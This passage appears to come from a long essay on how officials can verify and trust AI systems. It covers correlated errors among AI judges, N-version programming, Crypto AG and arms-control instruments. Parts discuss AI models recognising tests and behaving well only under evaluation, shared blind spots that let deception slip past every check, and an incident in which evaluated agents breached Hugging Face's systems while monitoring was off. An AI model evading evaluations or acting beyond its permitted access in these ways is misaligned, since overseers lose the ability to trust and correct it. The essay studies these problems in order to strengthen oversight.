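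Changes of this size make the 3/n bound unreliable. If a model recognised 40% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 60% would be informative, and the bound would rise from 3/n to 5/n, which is a minor problem. A more serious problem is that a model may be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, such as those that offer a dramatic chance to do harm. If it recognised all of those, its good behaviour in them would not limit how often it might do such harm in real use, however many tests were run.

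peralice's comparison can expose a model that behaves differently when told about a test, but a small difference is harder to interpret. If a model rarely cheated with or without the extra line, it might be honest, or it might have recognised the test both times.

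## Do several imperfect checks add up?

If a system may have recognised one test, the official can ask for another kind of test or a second evaluator. Engineers often work this way, hoping that many fallible checks can replace one that nobody questions. Coherentists have a similar hope for beliefs that support one another. When each check relies on the one before it, one failure can undermine the later ones. Several checks of the same thing are much safer, because a flaw gets through only if all of them miss it. But this holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that one check's failure does not make another's more likely.

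### What a second opinion adds

Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement is further evidence. Let H be a claim, and write X(H) for "expert X believes H". X's opinion should move a novice according to how likely X would be to believe H if it were true, compared with if it were false:

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H).

This is called a likelihood ratio. If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply it by

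P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

Suppose Y is the disciple of a guru, X, and believes whatever X believes. Y is then certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X. The ratio is also 1 (0.8/0.8) if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

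Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of honest AI systems and 30% of deceptive ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the official initially thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, the evaluator's approval should raise their confidence in its honesty to 75%. Approval from a second evaluator with the same record, who works independently, raises the ratio to 9 and the confidence to 90%. If the second evaluator only signs the first one's report, the official's confidence should stay at 75%. A second evaluator who borrows some of the first one's software might fall in between, approving 90% of the honest systems and 60% of the deceptive systems that the first approved. The combined ratio would then be 4.5, and the official's confidence about 82%.

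Goldman describes two ways Y can be at least partly independent of X. Y can reach H separately, such as through a different experiment. Or Y can study X's reasons, look for objections that X overlooked, and agree only after answering them. A critical reader of the evaluator's report can therefore add something without repeating any tests. Similarly, coherent beliefs support one another only if they would have been less likely to cohere had they been false, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee this.

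John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts' opinions as independent until they learn otherwise, and so count how many experts hold each view. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same colleagues. But novices can't easily find a better one, because judging whether experts depend on one another too much takes expertise, as Levy argues. He adds that lay people often think scientists should hardly ever defer to one another, which can make ordinary cooperation look like corruption.

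### Flaws that no check can see

Suppose three checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Each further such check divides that probability by ten.

Now suppose that 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of the checks can see, and that the 10% applies only to the others. The probability that all three checks miss a flaw is then

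0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, which is some fifty times higher. One check alone would miss 14.5% of flaws and two would miss about 6%, so the second check is very useful. The third helps a little, and further checks of the same kind do almost nothing, because the figure can't fall below 5%. (If each check missed 10% of all flaws, including the hidden ones, three checks would still miss 5.01%.)

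A different kind of check could do much more, even if it found only half of the hidden flaws and none of the others. Adding it to the other three would cut the proportion of flaws that get through from 5.1% to 2.6%, although by itself it would miss 97.5% of all flaws and look nearly worthless. No number of extra checks of the original kind could achieve the same reduction.

The 5% figure is invented. The real figure is hard to estimate, because a flaw that no check can detect gives the same results as no flaw. It could be much higher for deception by an AI system. If the system recognises tests and behaves well in them, all tests of its behaviour will miss the deception for the same reason.

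### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, software engineers try to get independent checks by having separate teams write the same program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts help because components wear out at different times. Programs fail because of design mistakes, not wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the success of spare hardware does not immediately carry over to them.

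Engineers were already using the method where lives were at stake. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats. Swedish railways used two to control signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

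Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

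Each program was very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, more than one program failed. Given how often each program failed, we would expect only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students from both universities made the shared faults, so the distance between the universities evidently gave little protection.

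About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles that three points on a line can form. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also thought that testing might remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If so, carefully tested programs would have fewer faults, but a larger proportion of those faults would be shared.

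### What the experiment showed about voting

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiment had given different results, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed from six programs before accepting them.

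Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that these shared failures are what matter. The published reports from UCLA gave no sign that anyone had tested for them. A NASA-led team did, using 20 programs from four universities and methods similar to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They seem to have the stronger argument, although all of these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

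Knight and Leveson's results still showed that the method greatly reduced failures. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and three programs voting together failed in about 40. But given the programs' individual failure rates, three voting together would have failed in only about one case in a million if their failures had been independent. Someone who assumed independence would have thought the system roughly forty times safer than it was.

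Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't settle whether the independence assumption is safe for systems that must almost never fail. The shared failures that matter would be so rare that finding them would take about as long as testing a single program to the same standard, which for some aircraft software means hundreds of thousands of years. Wheeler's test with a second compiler relies on a weaker assumption, that the two compilers don't share one particular malicious flaw.

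### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper, and people have started trying it again. Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, often in panels that vote. Both practices work better if the models make different mistakes.

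Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. But if the judges on a panel agree on a wrong answer, the panel gets it wrong whatever the reason for their agreement.

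A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. So even specialists may be unable to tell from a model's name or maker whether it will provide an independent second opinion.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families, or groups of related models, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated the panel's number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would give an equally stable average. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

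n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more such judges can't raise it above 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a different task with more definite answers.

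Better models do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Kim and colleagues had found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same across 130 models, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Similarly, Knight and Leveson suspected that as testing removes individual slips, a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes are shared.

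### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared errors also distort a judge's marks, because a judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it is marking will count that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Less accurate models received marks that were too high, especially if they came from the same company as the judge, while more accurate models received marks that were too low. This marking uses no information about which model gave an answer, so hiding the models' names would not help. The low marks for better models are a particular problem for anyone hoping to use a weaker, well-understood model to check a stronger one.

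Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Models tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflected real differences in accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

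When a model checks its own work, the judge is as similar to the author as it can be. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured their own output, so an official who asked a model to choose between its own report and a person's could end up with the worse one. Some public rankings that use a model as the judge leave that model out of the ranking to avoid this bias. But the results for similar models suggest that this is not enough, because the judge can still favour other models that make the same mistakes.

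### Which differences help

The table shows that some ways of making judges differ have almost no effect. Lower correlations and more effective votes are better. Here "frontier" means the most capable models, and "open-weight" means smaller models that anyone can download.

| Change | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels, or adding randomness | Kohli | Effective votes stay at about 2.2 |
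| Asking judges to reason step by step | Kohli | Effective votes fall from 2.2 to 1.9 |
| Using judges from different families | Kohli | Correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.39 |
| Using frontier judges from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | Correlation is 0.42, compared with 0.40 within one company |
| Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges | Hossain and colleagues | Effective votes rise from 1.9 to 3.8 |

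Using judges from different companies has had mixed results. It made a bigger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a panel that checks labels on goods sold online. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges still amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its judges share many errors.

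Mixing frontier and open-weight judges increased the number of effective votes most, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But more effective votes did not always mean more right answers. On the main test, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting together without the others were right 93.3% of the time. The open-weight judges made many more mistakes than the frontier judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

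People differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the questions about sentences, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because a human majority determined the right answers, so any misconception that most people share would count as correct. Still, the official has some reason to want people as well as models among the judges.

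None of these studies measured what happens when the checks use entirely different methods, such as when one evaluator tests a system's behaviour, another studies its internal workings and a third monitors it in use. These checks seem less likely to all miss the same problem than three models reading the same transcript. Nobody has shown how much less likely that is when the problem is deception, and all three evaluators might still depend on the same developer for access.

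Finding out whether checks make the same mistakes would require cases where somebody already knows the answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. Knight and Leveson needed their gold program for the same reason, and they acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, though they thought this very unlikely. An evaluator can build models that deceive in known ways and see which checks catch them. But if real deception takes a form the evaluator did not think of, all the checks could miss it, even if they performed well on the planted cases.

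## People, institutions, instruments and AI systems as the last link

However many checks the official combines, each one ends with a person, an institution, an instrument or, increasingly, another AI system. These fail in different ways, and some failures take much longer to discover than others. It also matters whether anyone will have to answer for a failure, since people who expect to answer for their mistakes have a reason to avoid them.

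### Guardians who need guardians

Strangers whom people rely on usually have an institution behind them. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro asked how societies control trust where personal ties can't. A saver who gives money to a fund manager, for example, has probably never met the manager, cannot watch the work and might not understand it. Several guardians therefore protect the saver. A licensing body decides who may manage funds, a professional association writes rules of procedure, auditors examine the accounts, and an insurer pays if money disappears.

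The saver usually can't check the guardians either. An auditor is another stranger with specialised knowledge and opportunities to abuse it, so someone has to license the auditors. The insurer might run out of money, so a regulator inspects its reserves. Shapiro observes that people protect trust and respond to its failure by trusting more people, which she compares to throwing good money after bad. She adds that guardians create new opportunities for abuse and can encourage worse work. For instance, a fund manager might follow the prescribed procedure exactly and ignore what the client needs.

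Guardians are still useful. A manager who wants to steal from an audited fund also has to deceive or bribe the auditor, which is harder as long as the auditor doesn't depend on the manager for work. Insurance helps too, because a saver who gets the money back no longer needs to know who was honest. But it covers only losses that money can make good. An official could insure a department against the cost of a faulty AI system, but no payment would make leaked tax records private again.

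### A neutral supplier with secret owners

Governments that bought encryption machines from Crypto AG had an institutional reason to trust it, because the company was based in Switzerland and Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's reputation for neutrality. But according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of the company from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. Some of the machines Crypto AG exported were strong, but others were weak enough for an intelligence service to break their encryption with realistic effort.

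GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes how several people investigated the company over the years without exposing it. In 1977, the company's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's communications office for help, and the office recommended getting hold of a suspect machine abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the office concluded that it could neither prove the accusation nor finally refute it. It had found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and the user documentation.

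The police tried again in 1994. Iran had imprisoned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months and accused him of spying. The company parted with him soon after his return, and the media took up the story. The police questioned Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers, but only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with German capital, but reported in May 1995 that they had been unable to identify the real owners. Two years later, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation, which it could have used to reassure nervous customers.

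The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company. It wanted to break the weak encryption itself, and later got the technical information it needed with the consent of the American services. Inside the Swiss service, only the head and one or two others knew. No defence minister heard about this until August 2019.

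The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the secret in a joint report on 11 February 2020, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020). This was almost fifty years after the two services bought the company and 43 years after the former head of research had correctly described what was going on. The exposure came from the owners' own records, through an internal CIA history of the operation that the journalists had obtained. No inspection of the company or its products had revealed the secret.

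GPDel assumes that the Swiss authorities themselves never received weak machines from Crypto AG, and attributes this partly to their ability to inspect the machines and influence their design. It concludes that a government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because only domestic development and production allow such control. That is sensible advice for countries that can follow it, but it doesn't always work. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold less secure machines to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to at least two private companies. The defence ministry closed the gap only after it learned of the problem, so being able to inspect a supplier evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will do so in time.

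The governments that bought weak machines could not have discovered who owned the company by studying its products, however skilled their engineers were. The number of other governments that bought the same machines also gave them little reason to trust the company, since most of those customers presumably trusted it only because it was Swiss.

By 2020 it was also hard to hold anybody to account. The company had split up two years earlier. A Swiss government office filed a criminal complaint about undeclared exports, but GPDel saw this as an attempt to avoid political responsibility by leaving the matter to the courts. GPDel could reach firm conclusions only because the intelligence service had kept its files on Crypto AG in a converted army bunker, which GPDel called a stroke of luck. Between 2011 and 2014, the service had destroyed other records that the rules required it to keep. An institution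 can outlast the people who made a decision, which should help with accountability, but only if the records survive and somebody outside has the power to demand them.

### A warhead detector built from old electronics

In arms control, each side expects the other to cheat if it can, so inspectors can't trust an instrument just because its supplier is respected. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, the visiting inspectors need to confirm that the objects they are shown are real warheads. They can do this by measuring each object's gamma radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The inspectors therefore need a device that makes the measurement, keeps it hidden and displays only whether the object has passed.

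Both sides have to trust this device. The host worries that it might secretly store the measurement for the visitors to read later, while the visitors worry that a hidden switch might make it approve a fake. So neither side will accept a device that it cannot examine if the other side built it.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser (2019) describe a possible solution in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor that Apple used in its early home computers. The device records a radiation template from an object that both sides accept as genuine, then compares each later object with it.

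The processor's age helps because its designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, and anyone sabotaging it at the factory would have had to foresee that use decades in advance. Wheeler's compiler test has a similar advantage because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attacker has acted.

The old processor is also much simpler than a modern one, with about 3,500 transistors instead of billions, and its parts are hundreds of times larger. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its circuits, so experts from both countries could compare a particular copy with a public plan. Nobody could do this for a modern chip in any reasonable time.

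Some trust remains even so. A forger could put a new chip inside an old case. The device also needs a radiation sensor, memory, a program and electronics that turn the sensor's signals into numbers, and a saboteur could attack any of these instead of the processor. The template is probably the weakest point. If the host provided a fake as the reference object, a device that worked perfectly would still approve every matching fake. The inspectors have to rule this out another way, such as by taking the reference object from a deployed missile they picked themselves.

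The two sides can reduce the remaining risk by making several copies and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. A host that rigged one copy in ten would have only a one-in-ten chance of the inspectors using it, and a host that rigged them all could be exposed by any copy the inspectors took apart.

An instrument like this can wear out, drift or be sabotaged. Testing it on known objects usually reveals wear and drift, but it may miss sabotage, because a hidden switch could stay off during the tests. The old processor is valuable because it makes such a switch very unlikely. Nobody can hold the device accountable for a mistake, and it would be pointless to blame the engineers who designed its processor in the 1970s. But the inspectors can rely on the processor without holding those engineers accountable, because the engineers had no opportunity to cheat in the relevant way.

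An official can't use the same approach for the AI system itself, because no processor from the 1970s could run a modern model. The approach might still work for simple equipment around the system, such as a device that blocks a network connection or counts how often someone opens the connection.

### What insiders notice and what they pass on

Institutions and instruments both depend on people paying attention to the right thing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had monitoring software that flagged the activity very effectively when the company later tried it on records of the incident. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the software was not running on those evaluations. It also reports that an internal team had seen early signs in late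 May. OpenAI's staff did not yet understand what the signs implied, and their significance was not apparent to the people who led its response to a related security problem in early July.

These failures could have happened without anyone being dishonest. The Swiss intelligence service understood what it knew about Crypto AG and kept it from the police. At OpenAI, the people who had the information seem not to have recognised its importance. An honest and competent person can still fail as the last link by looking at the wrong thing, or by finding what matters and not telling the person who needs to know. The official's usual evidence about people, such as their training and reputation, is a fairly weak guide to this kind of failure. Knowing whether an organisation has told its staff what to report and to whom would be more useful. OpenAI says that it has since made these rules clearer.

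Outsiders know about the early signs because OpenAI disclosed them. It also let METR investigate, on terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

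OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded late May. The scope also excluded how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor confirmed its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what the internal team saw in May and how little importance anyone gave it. Companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves, which is some reason to believe OpenAI's account. But this doesn't show that OpenAI disclosed every such fact.

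OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Shapiro found much the same difficulty with guardians. METR has no financial reason to please OpenAI, but it would learn much less if OpenAI stopped inviting it.

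The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. The first three would make investigators less dependent on what a company chooses to tell them, but interviews help only if staff feel able to speak freely.

Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling confidential information. The researcher replies that the information went to an outside evaluator, and that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

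An outsider couldn't settle such a dispute, because most of the evidence would be inside the company. The developer might well have good grounds, since any developer has to protect some information and a safety researcher who handles it carelessly can do real damage. But even if the developer was right about this researcher, colleagues who weren't sure exactly what they were allowed to share might become more cautious with an evaluator. The evaluator would probably not notice this caution, because staff who keep a worry to themselves give the same answers as staff who have none.

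People are easier to hold to account than institutions or instruments because they can lose their jobs and reputations, which usually encourages careful work. However, an employee answers first to an employer, who may not want what the public wants. An official who relies on an evaluator's interviews with a developer's staff should therefore ask what would happen to an employee who said something unwelcome.

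### Whether AI breaks the chain of trust

When the last link is a person or an institution, the official can at least ask who will answer for a mistake. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that research with AI removes this possibility where it matters most. Koskinen starts from Hardwig's view, shared by many philosophers of science, that scientists have no alternative to trusting one another. Training, peer review and record-keeping limit the risk, but scientists must also trust the people who run these controls.

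Trust here means something that a person can betray, so it makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists also depend on instruments, which can't take responsibility. On the usual view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, a scientist may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. The instrument is then one more link between people who can answer for their work. For example, a biologist who knows nothing about optics can use a microscope because an engineer can explain and vouch for it.

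With many AI systems, nobody both understands a result and can answer for it, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any human to follow fully. For example, if a laboratory uses machine learning to sort images of cells, the engineers may know how they trained the system but be unable to explain why it put a particular cell in one group and not another.

Koskinen considers three ways out and finds none satisfactory. The first is to focus on whether the system is reliable, or to define trust so broadly that people can trust machines. This tends to leave out the reasons philosophers thought scientists needed responsible colleagues. The second is to treat the system as a kind of partial agent that contributes to research but can't be responsible for anything, which accepts the gap. The third is to treat a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist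 taking responsibility for the whole, but the scientist would then be answering for a part they don't understand.

Taking responsibility for something one doesn't understand still has some value. Insurers do it all the time, and a scientist who would lose their reputation over a bad result has a strong reason to test the system thoroughly. But they can't explain a surprising result or predict where the system is likely to fail, which is presumably why the usual answer also required understanding.

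Machery, who thinks scientists only need to rely on one another, would reject the starting point of this argument. Someone who accepts it might still object that people are opaque too. An experienced pathologist often can't say exactly how they recognise a tumour, and Koskinen grants that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. So opacity alone can't be the problem. But the pathologist can be ashamed of a careless diagnosis, lose their licence for it, or tell a colleague that they were tired that day. People who rely on an equally opaque AI system have none of these protections, except through whoever made it or chose to use it.

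### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Anyone who relies on an opaque system has to decide what to do with their own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies for when an AI system is known to outperform people in some field. Under "preemption", a view Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities, the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. Under a "total evidence" view, the user gives the answer heavy weight but considers it together with their other reasons.

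The argument for preemption is that if a system is right more often than a doctor, a doctor who sometimes overrules it will usually make things worse. Lange replies that the system's output may not reflect everything the doctor knows, and that the system's success makes people forget this. The output also shows none of the hesitation or confusion that might warn people about a human expert. When it comes without reasons, as it often does, a doctor who sets aside their own reasons has none left.

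Suppose a certain kind of scan has only two possible diagnoses. A system diagnoses it correctly 95% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 77% of cases, since both are right in 76% (0.95 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 1% (0.05 × 0.2). When they agree, the diagnosis is right about 99% of the time (0.76/0.77). When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time (0.19/0.23).

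A doctor who weighs both opinions would still side with the system in every disagreement, and so would make the same diagnoses as a doctor who always adopts the system's verdict. But the doctor who always adopts the verdict would be 95% confident about every patient, while the one who weighs both opinions would know that the diagnosis is much less certain for 23% of patients, and could order another test for them. The benefit of weighing both opinions shrinks if the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears if the doctor looks at the system's answer before forming an opinion.

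Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

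Otherwise they should defer. This is closer to preemption than the name suggests, since a user who finds none of the four simply adopts the system's answer. Applying the rule also takes some work. A doctor who knows that a patient moved during a scan could reasonably suspect that the system missed this, but a doctor who can't tell what an opaque system has considered will often have to guess. Evidence of bias or recurring errors usually has to come from someone who has studied many cases.

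Lange claims that one advantage of the rule is that it helps people maintain their own expertise. This matters for verification chains as well as for doctors. If everyone who could have questioned a system stops practising the skill, nobody will be able to notice when its answers get worse, and the system will become the last link without anyone deciding that it should.

### Three grounds for trusting an AI source

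Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask what would make an AI system deserve trust as a source, and they name three grounds for trust. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer has an interest in people trusting AI, but they say current models do not fully meet the requirements they propose.

The first is demonstrated competence. Besides answering factual questions, a system should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, keep up with new information, and judge whether its own sources are reliable. They recommend that experts supervise the tests, and that people agree on a minimum standard for each field before a system is widely used.

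The second is falsifiability, by which Marchal and colleagues mean that people can find out where a system went wrong. The system should provide an account of its evidence, tools and reasoning, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They insist that this account must reflect how the system actually reached its answer. They cite research in which models' written reasoning was a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached. Such an account could be worse than none, because it would make readers more confident without giving them anything to check.

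The third ground is behaviour that people value in an informant, such as truthfulness, admitting ignorance and looking for evidence against one's own view. On this view, the system doesn't need honest intentions, because it serves the same purpose if it reliably behaves as an honest person would, whatever is going on inside it.

This avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". People can observe only a sample of a system's behaviour, and models that recognise tests may behave better in the sample than elsewhere. With a human informant, evidence about character gives a reason to expect similar behaviour when nobody is looking. A person who relies only on behaviour needs some other reason to expect this. Falsifiability might provide one if the account of the system's reasoning is faithful, but somebody would also have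 to check whether it is.

Marchal and colleagues also think that a source's trustworthiness depends partly on its surroundings, as a human expert's does on peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They suggest credentials that identify an AI agent and its developer, signed records of where information came from, and standard logs of what agents tell one another. If two trusted agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them, and would log its own reasoning for others to audit. The third agent would be a guardian in Shapiro's sense, so someone would have to vouch for it too. Still, investigators would have logs to examine after a failure, which is the kind of evidence the Swiss committee nearly lacked, and could use the credentials to identify which company to ask.

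### The reply that an instrument needs no accountability

A defender of AI can answer Koskinen by arguing that accountability matters only because it makes people more careful and honest, and so more likely to get things right. On this view, a system that already gets things right doesn't need to be held accountable. Marchal and colleagues note that their approach fits reliabilism, since it requires an AI system only to track truth reliably, not to understand what truth is.

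Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They were surely right to prescribe it, because they had seen that it worked. Aspirin was as opaque to them as many AI systems are to their users. The warhead inspectors don't need the designers of an old processor to vouch for it, either. These cases suggest that the usual condition on instruments is too strict. It may be enough for somebody to know how often an instrument is right and in what circumstances, without knowing how it works.

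But the person who measured the instrument still has to be honest and careful, so the need for accountability has moved from the instrument to that person. The doctors who relied on aspirin also relied on colleagues who reported what happened to their patients. Similarly, an official who treats an AI system as an instrument needs an evaluator who will answer for the figures. It may be acceptable for the chain to end there, because evaluators are people with reputations to lose.

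A measured success rate also applies only to a limited range of conditions, and understanding how an instrument works helps people see where that range ends. Imagine a system that is meant to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but has learned to recognise the scanner in the ward for the sickest patients. It would do very well in its own hospital and badly in the next one. An engineer who understood how it worked would predict this, whereas someone who knew only its success rate would discover the problem after patients had been misdiagnosed. For a system that sorts images, the straightforward but expensive remedy is to measure its success rate again whenever circumstances change, and to keep measuring it in use.

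The reply is weakest when the official wants to know whether a system is honest. Unlike aspirin, an AI system might behave differently during a trial, so its measured reliability would not be enough. The official would also want someone to be liable if the system turned out to be dishonest. The developer is the obvious candidate, but having to pay for every deception that is discovered also gives it a reason not to look for them. It would be better for the official to have a separate body investigate, with its own access to the system in use and no need to keep the developer's goodwill.

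## What makes unverified trust reasonable rather than blind

An official who finds an independent body to investigate an AI system still has to decide whether to believe that body, because nobody checks it. This trust isn't blind if the official has any real reason to think the body is reliable, but a weak reason may not be enough to make the trust reasonable. Whether it is reasonable also depends on what the official stands to lose and what would happen after a mistake.

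### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compares deciding to trust with placing a bet. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000. Waiting until Monday would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager at Hambros had got a bank in Amsterdam to agree to pay, without anyone signing anything. Hambros would profit from the shipowner's future business if he was honest and solvent, but might lose the £200,000 if he was not.

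Let p be the probability that the other party proves trustworthy, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if they don't. According to Coleman, someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when

p / (1 − p) > L / G,

which means that p has to be greater than L/(L + G). If the shipowner's future business was worth £5,000 to Hambros, L/G was 40, and the manager needed to be about 97.6% confident.

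The official is betting that the evaluator's report is right. Suppose the department wants the system to calculate benefit payments, and correcting its errors if the report is wrong would cost nine times what the system saves if the report is right. The bet is then worth taking only if p, the probability that the report is right, is above 0.9. If the department also wants to give the system access to tax records, and a leak would cost 999 times the gain, p has to be above 0.999.

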